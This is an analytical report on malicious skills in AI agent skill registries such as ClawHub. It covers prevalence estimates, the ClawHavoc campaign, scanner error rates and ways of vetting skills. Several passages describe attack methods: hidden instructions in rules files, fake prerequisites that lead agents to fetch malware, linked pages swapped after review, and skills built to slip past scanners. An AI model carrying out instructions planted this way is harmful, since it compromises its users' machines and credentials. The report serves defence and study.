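Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in a thousand to one in five. The low figures come from large registries where researchers ran suspicious skills and checked the results by hand. The high ones come from ClawHub in early February 2026, during the ClawHavoc campaign, or from studies that treat a scanner's warning as proof that a skill is malicious. Scanners catch most malicious skills in tests, but they also flag many harmless ones, so nearly all scanner warnings are wrong where malicious skills are rare.

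### Why the published figures differ

In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a Snyk report, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed each malicious ClawHub skill by hand. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, repeat a much higher ClawHub figure from other people's reports. The table lists both figures with the other main counts.

| Source | Skills covered | Malicious | Share |
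|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on SkillsMP and skills.rest, January 2026 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May 2026 | 206 | 0.3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 ever listed on ClawHub, to 3 February 2026 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | OpenClaw skills, early February 2026 | | about 17% |
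| *SkillGate* | ClawHub, February 2026 | 1,184 | roughly 20% |

Much of the difference comes from which registry was studied and when. The ClawHavoc attackers uploaded hundreds of skills within days, when ClawHub had fewer than 3,000. By the end of May, ClawHub had removed many of them and grown more than twentyfold. Its automated review then classed only 0.3% of skills as malicious. Koc and colleagues don't use that figure to estimate the true share of malicious skills, because errors in the automated verdicts would distort the estimate.

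Copies also inflate some totals. Two accounts published 81% of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench*. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed the identical copies in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, and only 193 skills were left. Copies matter for the risk to someone browsing a registry, who can come across any of them, but 50 copies of one skill are poor evidence of 50 attackers.

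Estimates differ most when a study counts risky features as malice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one critical issue in 534 skills (13.4%) and confirmed that 76 skills were malicious. They didn't have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum, but nobody has shown that the other 458 are malicious. They also separate malicious skills from vulnerable ones, which put users at risk even if the author meant no harm, for example by handling a password carelessly.

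*Context Matters* (2026) shows that the share of skills counted as malicious depends heavily on how many scanners must flag them. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one flagged 8,402 (31%), but all five flagged only 33 (0.12%). Across the whole study, which counted a skill as malicious if a single scanner flagged it, the share was 19.29%.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

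The 0.16% figure has the most careful method behind it. Liu and colleagues narrowed down their collection in three steps.

| Stage | Skills | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the two registries | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed by two researchers | 157 | 0.16% |

The researchers first searched every skill for 14 patterns, such as code that collects access keys or instructions that override the user's. They used text-matching rules for the code and a language model to help with the instructions. This search flagged 4,287 skills, and they ran each one several times in an isolated container, with fake credentials as bait and a 60-second limit. If a skill sent the fake credentials out or contacted an undocumented address, for example, it went on to manual review. Two researchers separately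 reviewed the 762 skills that reached this stage, and both had to judge a skill at least probably malicious for it to count. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for testing security.

SkillsMP had 136 of the confirmed skills (0.19% of its total) and skills.rest had 21 (0.08%).

Liu and colleagues call 157 a lower bound. They never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and a one-minute test is too short to catch an attack that waits longer. They later re-examined 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed and found that about eight (1.9%) were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 80 more malicious skills, raising the overall share to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that never fired during the test. If all such candidates were malicious too, the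 share would exceed 4%. Code that waits for a certain file or setting is often harmless, though, so this figure is only an upper bound, and it leaves out the skills they never ran.

The count may also be too high. Yang and colleagues relabelled the 157 skills according to whether the skill's author intended to harm the user. They upheld 95 as malicious and judged 34 benign. They labelled the other 28 either risky, meaning the skill had a legitimate purpose but potentially harmful behaviour, or suspicious, meaning they couldn't determine the author's intent. By their labels, the share of confirmed malicious skills falls to just under 0.1%.

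This is hard to reconcile with the 99.6% precision that Liu and colleagues report, which would mean that almost none of their confirmed cases were mistakes. But they measured precision on 300 skills they had labelled themselves, so another team with a stricter definition could disagree. They also point out that the registries removed all 157 skills, but a registry may well remove a skill that is only risky, so the removals don't show what the skills' developers intended.

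One publisher's 85 brand-impersonating skills complicate the count further. Treating them as a single attack would leave 73 of the original 157.

### The ClawHavoc totals

Three totals for ClawHavoc are in circulation. They come from two companies that counted different things.

| Date | Total | Source | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2026 | 341 | Koi | Audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub |
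| 5 February 2026 | 1,184 | Antiy | Malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository |
| 16 February 2026 | 824 | Koi | Further scanning as ClawHub grew past 10,700 skills |

The largest total, Antiy's 1,184 packages, is eleven days older than the 824, so the totals don't show a campaign that kept growing. Antiy's count was higher because it included packages that ClawHub had already removed. Antiy may also have counted some skills more than once. It attributes 677 packages to the account hightower6eu, but its timeline credits that account with 354 skills in the mass release that began on 31 January. New versions or repeat uploads could explain the gap. The 1,184 packages came from 12 accounts, and the two busiest supplied 90% of them.

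Koi's two totals are easier to compare. The number of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but their share fell from 11.9% to less than 8% because the registry grew faster. Six of the original 341 were not part of ClawHavoc, and Koi attributed them to other techniques.

The figure of roughly 20% in *SkillGate* comes from dividing Antiy's 1,184 malicious packages by the number of skills listed on ClawHub. Antiy found 3,498 skills there after the removals. Adding the malicious packages back makes them 25% of the total, and a share of 20% would require about 5,900 entries. Both percentages compare packages, many of them already removed, with skills, so neither measures a user's chance of coming across a malicious skill.

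Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined ClawHub in the same week and confirmed only 76 malicious skills, mainly because they counted just the cases they had reviewed by hand. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under other names or accounts separately. Eight of the 76 were still available when the team published its findings on 5 February.

### How scanners inspect a skill

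Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, including four that registries use. Two rely entirely on fixed rules. One, ClawHub's own scanner, which they call ClawHub-Mod, searches files for signs of credential theft, prompt injection and similar behaviour. The other, the community-made skillscan-security, also looks for combinations, such as code that reads a secret and then contacts the network.

Cisco's skill-scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector both use a language model alongside rules. In skill-scanner, the model can add findings or raise their severity ratings, but it can't remove any. In SkillSpector, the model reviews every finding in a further pass and drops those it can't confirm.

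The other two leave most of the judgement to an agent. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard has an agent gather background on the skill, audit its contents and then review its own findings. The community-made skill-vetter is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through another skill's files. Yang and colleagues ran it in Claude Code without web access.

ClawHub scans skills with ClawHub-Mod, SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard. Another registry, SkillMD, uses skill-scanner and SkillSpector. The researchers couldn't study the three scanners on skills.sh, which run only as remote services. SkillsMP and skills.rest, the two registries where Liu and colleagues found their 157 skills, have no scanner.

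### How often scanners are wrong

SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the 84,560 ClawHub skills with a usable report. This result led Yang and colleagues to ask how reliable such scanners are.

The paper measures errors on skills with known labels from seven datasets. Its abstract gives the total as 1,147, but its tables list 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, or 1,477. The published error rates match the larger number.

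The next table shows each scanner with the language model, if any, that gave it the highest F1 score. F1 is 2*C* / (2*C* + *M* + *W*), where *C* is the number of malicious skills caught, *M* is the number missed and *W* is the number of harmless skills wrongly flagged. A perfect scanner scores 1.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter | 7.0% | 6.3% | 0.943 |
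| skill-scanner | 4.9% | 17.8% | 0.919 |
| SkillSpector | 5.8% | 22.2% | 0.902 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 13.9% | 8.5% | 0.898 |
| skillscan-security | 14.9% | 50.4% | 0.771 |
| ClawHub-Mod | 92.6% | 0% | 0.139 |

No registry in the study uses skill-vetter, the best scanner overall. Skill-scanner, the best one that a registry uses, missed slightly fewer malicious skills than skill-vetter but flagged almost three times as many benign ones. ClawHub-Mod never flagged a benign skill, but it caught only 66 of the 886 malicious ones.

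These rates depend heavily on the language model. Skill-vetter flagged 6.3% of the benign skills with Qwen3.6, a model with downloadable weights, and 30.8% with GPT-5.4. Results also change from one run to the next. When Yang and colleagues scanned Liu and colleagues' collection of skills three times with the same model and settings, AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64.3% of them and SkillSpector on 57.4%. The overall scores hardly changed because errors in one run roughly balanced errors in another, so a stable score doesn't mean that the verdict on a particular skill is reliable.

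The choice of test skills matters at least as much. Researchers wrote 643 of the 886 malicious skills for testing, so those 643 may differ from what attackers publish. On a dataset that Yang and colleagues kept apart from their main test, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills, or 71%. The 7.0% error rate in the table therefore applies to one mixture of attacks, and the rate can be very different on another.

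*MalSkillBench* found the same problem in a test with 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, caught 21.6% of the malicious skills overall but 87.9% of the 703 that came from real attackers. Most of those 703 installed malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognising. VirusTotal caught only 9.1% of the real attackers' skills that stole credentials. A registry that tested VirusTotal only on recent attacks would consider it one of the best scanners until attackers changed their methods.

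False-alarm rates vary just as widely. With its language model turned on, Cisco's scanner flagged 17.8% of benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test and 36.6% in *MalSkillBench*. Without the model, it flagged 33 of 60 benign skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) when judged by its number of alerts, and turning the model on didn't solve the problem. The studies used different benign skills, models and cut-offs, so none of these figures is the scanner's true false-alarm rate.

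Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report better results for Snyk's own scanner. Its critical-level checks caught 90–100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. But the researchers had used the same scanner to find those malicious skills, so it was bound to do well on them. A sample of 100 skills is also too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, even among popular skills.

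SkillSpector's results on ClawHub suggest that tests may understate how often scanners flag benign skills. In the test, it flagged between 7.0% and 22.2% of benign skills, depending on the model, but it advised against 45.8% of all skills on ClawHub. Unless a large part of the registry is malicious, most of those warnings are about skills that aren't malicious. Some of those skills may still have real weaknesses, and ClawHub may run the scanner with a different model.

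### Why harmless skills get flagged

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind the false alarms. The largest group (36%) involved access to credentials or local data. A scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for its user, because it sent its access key to the service that had issued it. Such services use these keys to identify their customers.

*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for research, reports the same problem. A scanner flagged critical issues in 11 skills, eight of which openly named an access key in their own header. The library's maintainers had already identified this pattern, in which a skill reads its own key and calls its own service, as a regular source of false alarms.

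Other harmless skills resemble attacks because they run commands or give the agent firm orders. One contained an instruction not to ask for permission before moving to phase 3, which a scanner flagged as an attempt to bypass the user's approval. Another used the official command for installing SDKMAN, a tool for managing software development kits, which SkillSpector flagged because somebody might tamper with the download. In 6% of the findings, a scanner couldn't inspect everything and treated that as a sign of danger.

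Many of these mistakes are hard to avoid with rules, because harmful and harmless skills do the same things. One rule in skillscan-security, for undeclared network access, matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign ones. Making it stricter would catch more attacks but also block more benign skills. More context can help. *Scientific Agent Skills* cites an earlier survey which found that comparing a flagged skill with the rest of its repository resolved most suspicions.

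### Why malicious skills get through

Scanners that rely on rules mostly miss attacks their rules don't describe. One skill, evilweather, added a key that allowed its holder to log in to the machine. SkillSpector's rules covered this, but skill-scanner's didn't. Attacks in plain language are even harder to detect. A ClawHavoc skill for finding lost bitcoin contained instructions for the reader to download and run a program, but no command that a rule could match.

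Scanners that use a language model often detect the harmful part of a skill but still let it through. This accounted for 64.3% to 90.4% of their misses, depending on the scanner. In 92 cases, skill-vetter identified malicious instructions but dismissed them because the skill's files had no code to carry them out. This reasoning fails when a skill lists a false prerequisite, because the malware is on somebody else's server. In another test, DeepSeek-V4 treated a ClawHavoc skill's fake requirement as a set-up step for the user and reported no threat.

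Yang and colleagues added instructions to skill-vetter to address the errors they had found, and its average F1 rose in eight of nine comparisons. With GPT-5.4 on one dataset, it falsely flagged an average of 8.7 of 150 benign skills, down from 66.3, and missed an average of 6.3 of 150 malicious skills, down from 10.7.

A scan also covers only what a skill contains at the time. AIR's skill passed because the company didn't change the linked page until after the scan. Researchers have shown that attackers can get past scanners by disguising a harmful step, hiding it or dividing it among several skills.

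### What to make of scanners that disagree

Koc and colleagues tested how well a registry could reduce errors by comparing the results of several scanners. They used 67,453 skills on ClawHub that had all been examined by VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and SkillSpector. At least one of the three flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 468, or 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

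For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest kappa for any pair was 0.082.

The scanners disagree largely because they examine different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware in files, while SkillSpector checks what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. No scanner had flagged 24.3% of them, but ClawHub's review caught these using other information, such as where the skill came from. Among the 25,504 skills judged merely suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%.

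Requiring all three scanners to agree would be a poor test of malice. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills the registry considered malicious, so at least 192 would have passed. At most 14 of the 468 skills with three flags were among those 206. Acting on any single flag would block more than half the registry.

These comparisons use ClawHub's verdicts as the reference, and a language model produced nearly all of them. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so the two could share some mistakes.

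*After the Party* (2026) checked ClawHub's three scanners against separate reference judgements. Of the 61,990 listings covered, at least one scanner had flagged 24,148, and all three had flagged 446. The most sensitive scanner, which used a language model, caught only 61.06% of the skills that should have been flagged according to the reference judgements. By the same standard, about a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged should have been flagged. A flag can mean either suspicious or malicious, so these missed skills were not necessarily malicious. The language-model scanner had labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and only one malicious.

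### Why most warnings can be false

Even an accurate scanner gives mostly false warnings when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% are malicious, the rate in Liu and colleagues' count. It then has 160 malicious skills and 99,840 harmless ones. If skill-vetter performs as it did in Yang and colleagues' main test, it catches 93.0% of the malicious skills, or about 149, and wrongly flags 6.3% of the harmless ones, or about 6,290. Only 2.3% of its roughly 6,439 warnings are correct.

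The proportion of a scanner's warnings that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* is the share of malicious skills the scanner catches, and *f* is the share of harmless skills it flags. When *p* is tiny, there are so many more harmless skills than malicious ones that even a small *f* can make most warnings false.

The warnings are still useful. Overall, one skill in 625 is malicious, compared with about one in 43 among flagged skills and about one in 8,500 among the rest. Someone who avoids every flagged skill is much safer, but also turns down thousands of harmless ones. At the average cost in Yang and colleagues' test, a registry could scan all 100,000 skills with Qwen3.6 for about $116. If a person then spent 15 minutes on each warning, the review would take about 1,600 hours.

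The next table shows how the results change when malicious skills are more common. It applies the same error rates to other published figures for the share of skills that are malicious, and includes Cisco's skill-scanner for comparison.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Correct warnings from skill-vetter | Correct warnings from skill-scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (after relabelling) | 1.5% | 0.5% |
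| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues' count) | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 1.9% (Snyk's confirmed cases on ClawHub) | 22% | 9% |
| 11.9% (Koi's first audit of ClawHub) | 67% | 42% |
| 20% (the highest estimate) | 79% | 57% |

When about 6.3% of skills are malicious, half of skill-vetter's warnings are correct. A ClawHub user would have had good reason to believe a warning during the first days of ClawHavoc. A few months later, after the registry had grown and removed the known attacks, the same warning would probably have been false.

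These calculations assume that scanners have the same error rates in a registry as in a test. Judging by SkillSpector's results on ClawHub, they may flag far more harmless skills in practice, so even fewer warnings would be correct. The outcome is also less predictable because attackers often publish copies of the same skill. If a scanner recognises one copy, it will probably catch them all, but otherwise it may miss the whole campaign.

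Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the last few malicious skills. If skill-vetter caught all 160 instead of 149, the proportion of correct warnings would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%. *SkillGate* describes a scanner that misses more malicious skills but raises fewer false alarms. In its developers' test, which used attacks that researchers had planted in ordinary skills, the scanner caught 76.9% of malicious skills and flagged 1.13% of benign ones. In the same registry of 100,000 skills, it would catch about 123 malicious skills and flag about 1,130 harmless ones, so nearly one warning in ten would be right. It would miss 37 malicious skills, compared with 11 for skill-vetter.

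## What should vetting consist of, and whose job is it?

To vet a shared skill properly, somebody has to read everything in its folder, make sure the agent gets exactly the version they read, and limit what the agent can do with it. Users can do the reading, but they depend on registries and agent makers for much of the rest. These companies do more than they did in early 2025, though they still leave the final decision to the user.

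### Who should do the checking

When Pillar Security reported the Rules File Backdoor, Cursor and GitHub both held users responsible for the risk. According to Karliner, Cursor took this position on 6 March 2025 and kept it after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration the next day. GitHub gave the same answer on 12 March.

A good argument for this position is that an agent is supposed to follow its rules file, and the user knows best what the file is for. A team might have a sound reason to load a script from an unfamiliar address, and Cursor has no way to check whether that address belongs to the team. But people can only review what the software shows them. Pillar's instructions were invisible on GitHub's review page, so even a careful user would have approved them. GitHub's position became more reasonable when it later added a warning about hidden text.

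Cursor's *Agent Security* describes the editor's current protections. By default, the agent needs the user's approval before it runs a terminal command or changes a configuration file. Users can let some commands run automatically, but Cursor calls these settings "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". The editor can also show a prompt asking whether the user trusts a new project, but this feature is off by default, and its restricted mode breaks the AI features. For untrusted projects, Cursor recommends a basic text editor. Users therefore have to suspect a project before they open it, and by default no prompt reminds them to.

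In April 2026, GitHub released gh skill, a command for installing skills from GitHub repositories. GitHub (2026) warns that it hasn't verified the skills and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts. It advises users to inspect them first with a preview command. This still leaves the judgement to users but gives them better tools for it.

Registries have taken on part of the job. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* describes audits of more than 60,000 skills by the security companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. If an audit finds a skill malicious, the site hides it from the leaderboard and search results. The installer also shows each skill's risk level before installation. One check by a registry can protect everyone who visits. A registry can also see patterns that a single user can't, such as one account publishing hundreds of skills within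 days.

But scanners make mistakes, and attackers can practise against them. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes how researchers first tested Cisco's skill-scanner, found several ways past it and submitted fixes. They got past every scanner they tested, according to the software-security company Mend.io's *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, and three of their four malicious skills took less than an hour to build. ClawHub scans its listings too, but OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* advises users to install only content they "understand and trust". ClawHub doesn't patch other people's skills, and OpenClaw directs reports of flaws in them to the publisher.

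In their analysis of the skill format, Li and colleagues argue that users can't fix the worst problems, such as the unlimited approval that comes with installation, because the format itself causes them. They compare skills with ChatGPT plugins, an earlier system for which OpenAI took more responsibility. OpenAI reviewed every plugin before listing it. A plugin could use only the operations it had declared, and its code ran on the provider's servers instead of the user's machine.

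That control had drawbacks, since plugins took programming skill to write and couldn't describe long procedures. Few people adopted them, and OpenAI shut the system down in April 2024. Anyone can write a skill, which is much of the format's appeal, and a compulsory review would slow people down. Li and colleagues accept that such a review works only if reviewers can keep up with submissions.

Each vetting job is best given to whoever can do it. A user knows whether a skill for writing release notes has any reason to open the folder of SSH keys. A registry can remove a listing and look for its copies under other names. Only the agent's maker can verify a pinned version or enforce a limit on every skill, so advising users to be careful doesn't accomplish either.

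### What the official guidance asks

OWASP, a foundation that publishes free security guidance, divides the work in a similar way. In the June draft of its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), publishers have to sign their skills and request only the permissions they need. Platforms have to scan skills, verify publishers' identities, warn users about risky permissions and remove malicious skills quickly. Users have to install only from publishers they trust, check permissions, and review their installed skills from time to time. OWASP published version 1.0 on 17 August, according to Mend.io.

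The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a guide that helps developers write instructions that lead an AI code assistant to produce secure code (Balter and Wheeler, 2025, *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*), so it is of little help in judging an instruction file written by a stranger.

Some companies follow parts of OWASP's advice. ClawHub's risk analysis uses the OWASP list, according to OpenClaw, and GitHub's new command can pin versions. But OWASP also wants installers to reject unsigned skills, and GitHub lets people install skills it hasn't verified. GitHub also recommends security settings to publishers but doesn't require them. These examples don't show how many developers follow the advice given to users, but the habits practitioners reported to Salerno and colleagues suggest many would skip at least some of it.

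### Reading the whole folder

Karliner recommends reviewing rules files as strictly as executable code. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* has a checklist for reviewing skills. The reviewer reads every file in the folder, then runs the scripts in a sandbox to check that they behave as described. The reviewer also looks for instructions to ignore safety rules or hide actions from the user, searches for network calls, lists the commands the agent would run, and confirms that each link leads to the expected domain. Anthropic also advises against letting authors review their own skills.

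A reviewer using the checklist would have caught most of the ClawHavoc skills, which needed a program from an unknown server. The reviewer could also have caught AIR's brand-landingpage skill by checking its links carefully, but the checklist can't be used to predict what a linked page will contain next month. Anthropic rates any script or network access as a high concern, but many legitimate skills have both, so a reviewer can use a high rating to decide where to look but not whether to install the skill.

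The reviewer should check for hidden characters before reading, or they may miss part of the file. A program can do this quickly, with few false alarms if it rejects only long runs of tag characters. An agent could run the same check whenever it loads a file, which would protect people who never see GitHub's warning. The check would not catch malicious instructions written in visible text.

### Keeping the version that somebody approved

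Most copied skills have no link to their source, so Seddik recommends that platforms distribute versioned references instead of copies. A project would then contain an entry naming the skill's repository and version, and a tool would fetch the files. After an attack, people could search for that entry, as developers searched for event-stream 3.3.6, and could receive a corrected version.

GitHub's command still copies the folder, but it also writes the source repository, the version and a fingerprint of the original folder into SKILL.md, so the record stays with the file when somebody copies it again. A later update check can compare that fingerprint with the source. The record helps people trace copies if nobody has altered it, but it can't prove where a file came from, because anyone can edit or delete those lines.

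References can also deliver an attack, since automatic updates would have brought the malicious Paperclip document to everyone who had the skills. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, the command takes the latest tagged release when the user names no version, or the current state of the main branch if there is no tagged release. If the user pins a version, the update command skips that skill. This blocks a bad update but also delays a security fix until the user upgrades.

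GitHub also offers immutable releases, which nobody can alter after publication, not even someone who controls the repository. GitHub describes people who pin such a release as "fully protected". That is true of the files in the release if the agent verifies what it receives, which several agents failed to do before the Plugin4Shell fixes. The protection doesn't extend to anything outside the skill's folder that the skill may depend on.

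Li and colleagues describe a January 2026 demonstration by the security company SafeDep. A skill's script was written to install a Python package without specifying a version. At the time of the review, the package was harmless or didn't exist. An attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the script would install it the next time it ran, even though no file in the skill had changed. Skill authors can prevent this by pinning the packages their scripts use.

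Linked instructions, such as those in AIR's experiment, are harder to pin. Mend.io suggests saving a copy of the linked page inside the reviewed folder, or recording the page's fingerprint each time the agent loads it. A saved copy works well for a style guide, but it soon goes out of date if it covers software that changes every week.

Li and colleagues would also tie the user's approval to one exact version, so that an altered skill needs a new approval. To avoid asking users at every update, they suggest asking only when the change is large enough. But an attack can consist of only a small change, such as a different web address.

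### What a signature proves

To sign a skill, a publisher combines a fingerprint of its files with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check that the key's owner signed these files and that nobody has altered them since. In NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers the entire folder, and the strict check fails if somebody adds a file. The sample code in OWASP's June draft checks only one file, so an attacker could replace a script next to it without invalidating the signature.

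A skill's signature proves only its origin. NVIDIA tells its users, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe", and recommends signing only after a scan and a review. An attacker can sign a malicious skill with their own key, and an honest publisher can sign a skill that links to a page somebody else later takes over.

Signatures are more useful against imitation. The publisher who impersonated 85 brands could not have produced those companies' signatures without stealing their keys. But signatures help only if users or their tools know which key belongs to which company and stop when a signature is missing. Since outsiders also publish genuine skills for well-known products, a registry would have to verify the identities of small publishers too. That would have made it harder for the ClawHavoc attackers to set up accounts, but it wouldn't have shown users what the attackers' skills did.

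### Limiting what a skill can do

A reviewer will sometimes miss an attack, so it helps to limit what a skill can do. A sandbox without network access would have stopped AIR's skill from fetching its instructions, but it would also stop any skill that legitimately needs the web. Li and colleagues note that skills for processing documents often need to read and write files throughout a project, and they propose matching the sandbox to each skill's declared needs. A skill can declare some of these needs in optional fields, but the format doesn't require an agent to enforce them.

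OWASP's *Skill Development Best Practices* recommends that, before installing anything, the installer show a plan of the skills, hooks, settings and instruction files it will add, the commands it will run, and the addresses it will contact afterwards. The user could then see, for example, that a skill for writing changelogs would also install a hook. Users may learn to click past these plans, as they do other requests, although they would see only one per installation.

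*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes checking such limits mathematically. Its tool, SkillFortify, estimates the highest level of access (none, read, write or full control) a skill could need for each kind of resource, then compares that with what the skill declares. The estimate errs on the high side, so a skill that passes can't exceed its declared access within the paper's model of how skills behave. A second proof covers a running skill, but it assumes an environment that enforces the limits.

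Bhardwaj tested the tool on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills and reports no false alarms and an F1 score of 96.15%, which means it caught 250 malicious skills and missed 20. One part of the tool, which traces how information moves through a skill, caught nothing that simple pattern matching had missed, although Bhardwaj still claims in the paper's introduction that combining the two finds more.

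The larger difficulty is that a skill can do harm while staying within its declared limits. An email skill has to send email, so proving that it does nothing else wouldn't rule out a blind copy to an attacker. Li and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable way to predict everything a page of ordinary English might lead an agent to do. Formal checks are therefore more promising for a skill's scripts than for its instructions.

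### Company lists and home-made skills

A company can spare its developers most of this work by reviewing skills once and keeping the approved versions in its own store. OWASP recommends this, and Anthropic advises keeping a record of each skill's owner, version and outside dependencies. The company can also withdraw a bad skill from everyone at once if its tools track installations. Mend.io argues that companies should control skills in their own repositories because registries don't share their decisions, so an attacker blocked by one registry can publish on another. Mend.io sells tools for securing repositories, but its point about registries is sound.

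Anthropic now scans the skills and plugins that members of Enterprise organisations upload. Scanning is on by default for organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. The scan blocks a skill it considers malicious, and someone with the right permission can allow that version but not later ones. It skips skills the organisation already had when scanning began. Company controls also do little to protect a developer working alone, or to catch a file that reaches an agent through the Downloads folder.

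Hoppe prefers writing one's own skills, which avoids having to trust a stranger. For a short skill, this may also take less time than a proper review. Some risk remains because many people would ask a model to write the skill, and the invented package react-codeshift first appeared in files that a model had written. Anthropic's scan also skips skills that people create with Claude. The author still has to check that every package and address in the file exists and belongs to the right people.

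### Which repositories to check first

Nobody can review millions of skills by hand, so it matters where reviewers start. Working from the copying records, Seddik used a model to rank repositories by how likely others were to copy from them, based only on data from before 1 April 2026. Seddik calculated that removing every high-risk skill from the top 100 repositories would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of high-risk skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. About a quarter of the prevented adoptions were copies of copies.

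The model's list also did better when Seddik moved the dividing date a month earlier or later. Even a list chosen in hindsight would have prevented only about a quarter of the adoptions, because roughly half involved new skills. The model's list therefore prevented about 60% of the adoptions that this method could have prevented. A registry or GitHub could benefit a lot from reviewing 100 well-chosen repositories, but it would also have to watch for new skills. It would need to cover every agent too, since a third of the copies between agents' folders move from one product to another.

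The 14.9% is better evidence for choosing between two lists than for predicting how much safer developers would be. It isn't the share of attacks that an audit would stop, because many "high-risk" skills are legitimate and real reviewers would leave those in place. The calculation also assumes that people don't find the removed skills elsewhere and that attackers don't move to repositories further down the list.

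### One skill, check by check

Suppose a developer finds a skill called release-notes on a registry. It has 4,000 installs, a clean scan and an unfamiliar publisher. Its folder contains SKILL.md and a script for checking links. The example is invented, but the checks are the ones described above.

1. The developer starts with the origin. The repository's history shows that the skill arrived in one commit with thirty others, so the publisher probably copied it. A search finds an older version in another project. The copy has one extra line, which tells the agent to follow an online style guide and not to bother the user with formatting questions.
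2. A program lists the invisible characters in both versions. It finds one joiner inside an emoji and no tag characters, so the developer can trust what they see on the screen.
3. They read the files. The extra line could be ordinary advice, but it lets whoever controls the style guide give the agent instructions later. The guide's domain has no connection with either project. The page is harmless today, which settles very little.
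4. They read the script and run it in a container that holds no passwords or keys. It contacts only the links in the test document. It also asks for a Python package without a version, so they check that this is the real package and pin it.
5. They give the clean scan and the install count little weight. Neither would have changed if the publisher had added the link in order to replace the page later.
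6. They choose the older version without the link, install it at an exact commit and save a fingerprint of the folder after making their change. If they update it, they will compare the two versions before accepting the new one.
7. They keep the agent in a sandbox where it can read the project and write the release notes. The script needs network access, so they let it run only when they ask for it.

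The developer still can't know whether the publisher meant harm by the extra line, but doesn't need to, because the skill works without it. They might also notice at the third step that the useful part is only a few sentences about sorting changes into groups, which they could write themselves more quickly than they could finish the checks. But reviewing a skill with twenty tested scripts for filling in tax forms would probably be worth the time.
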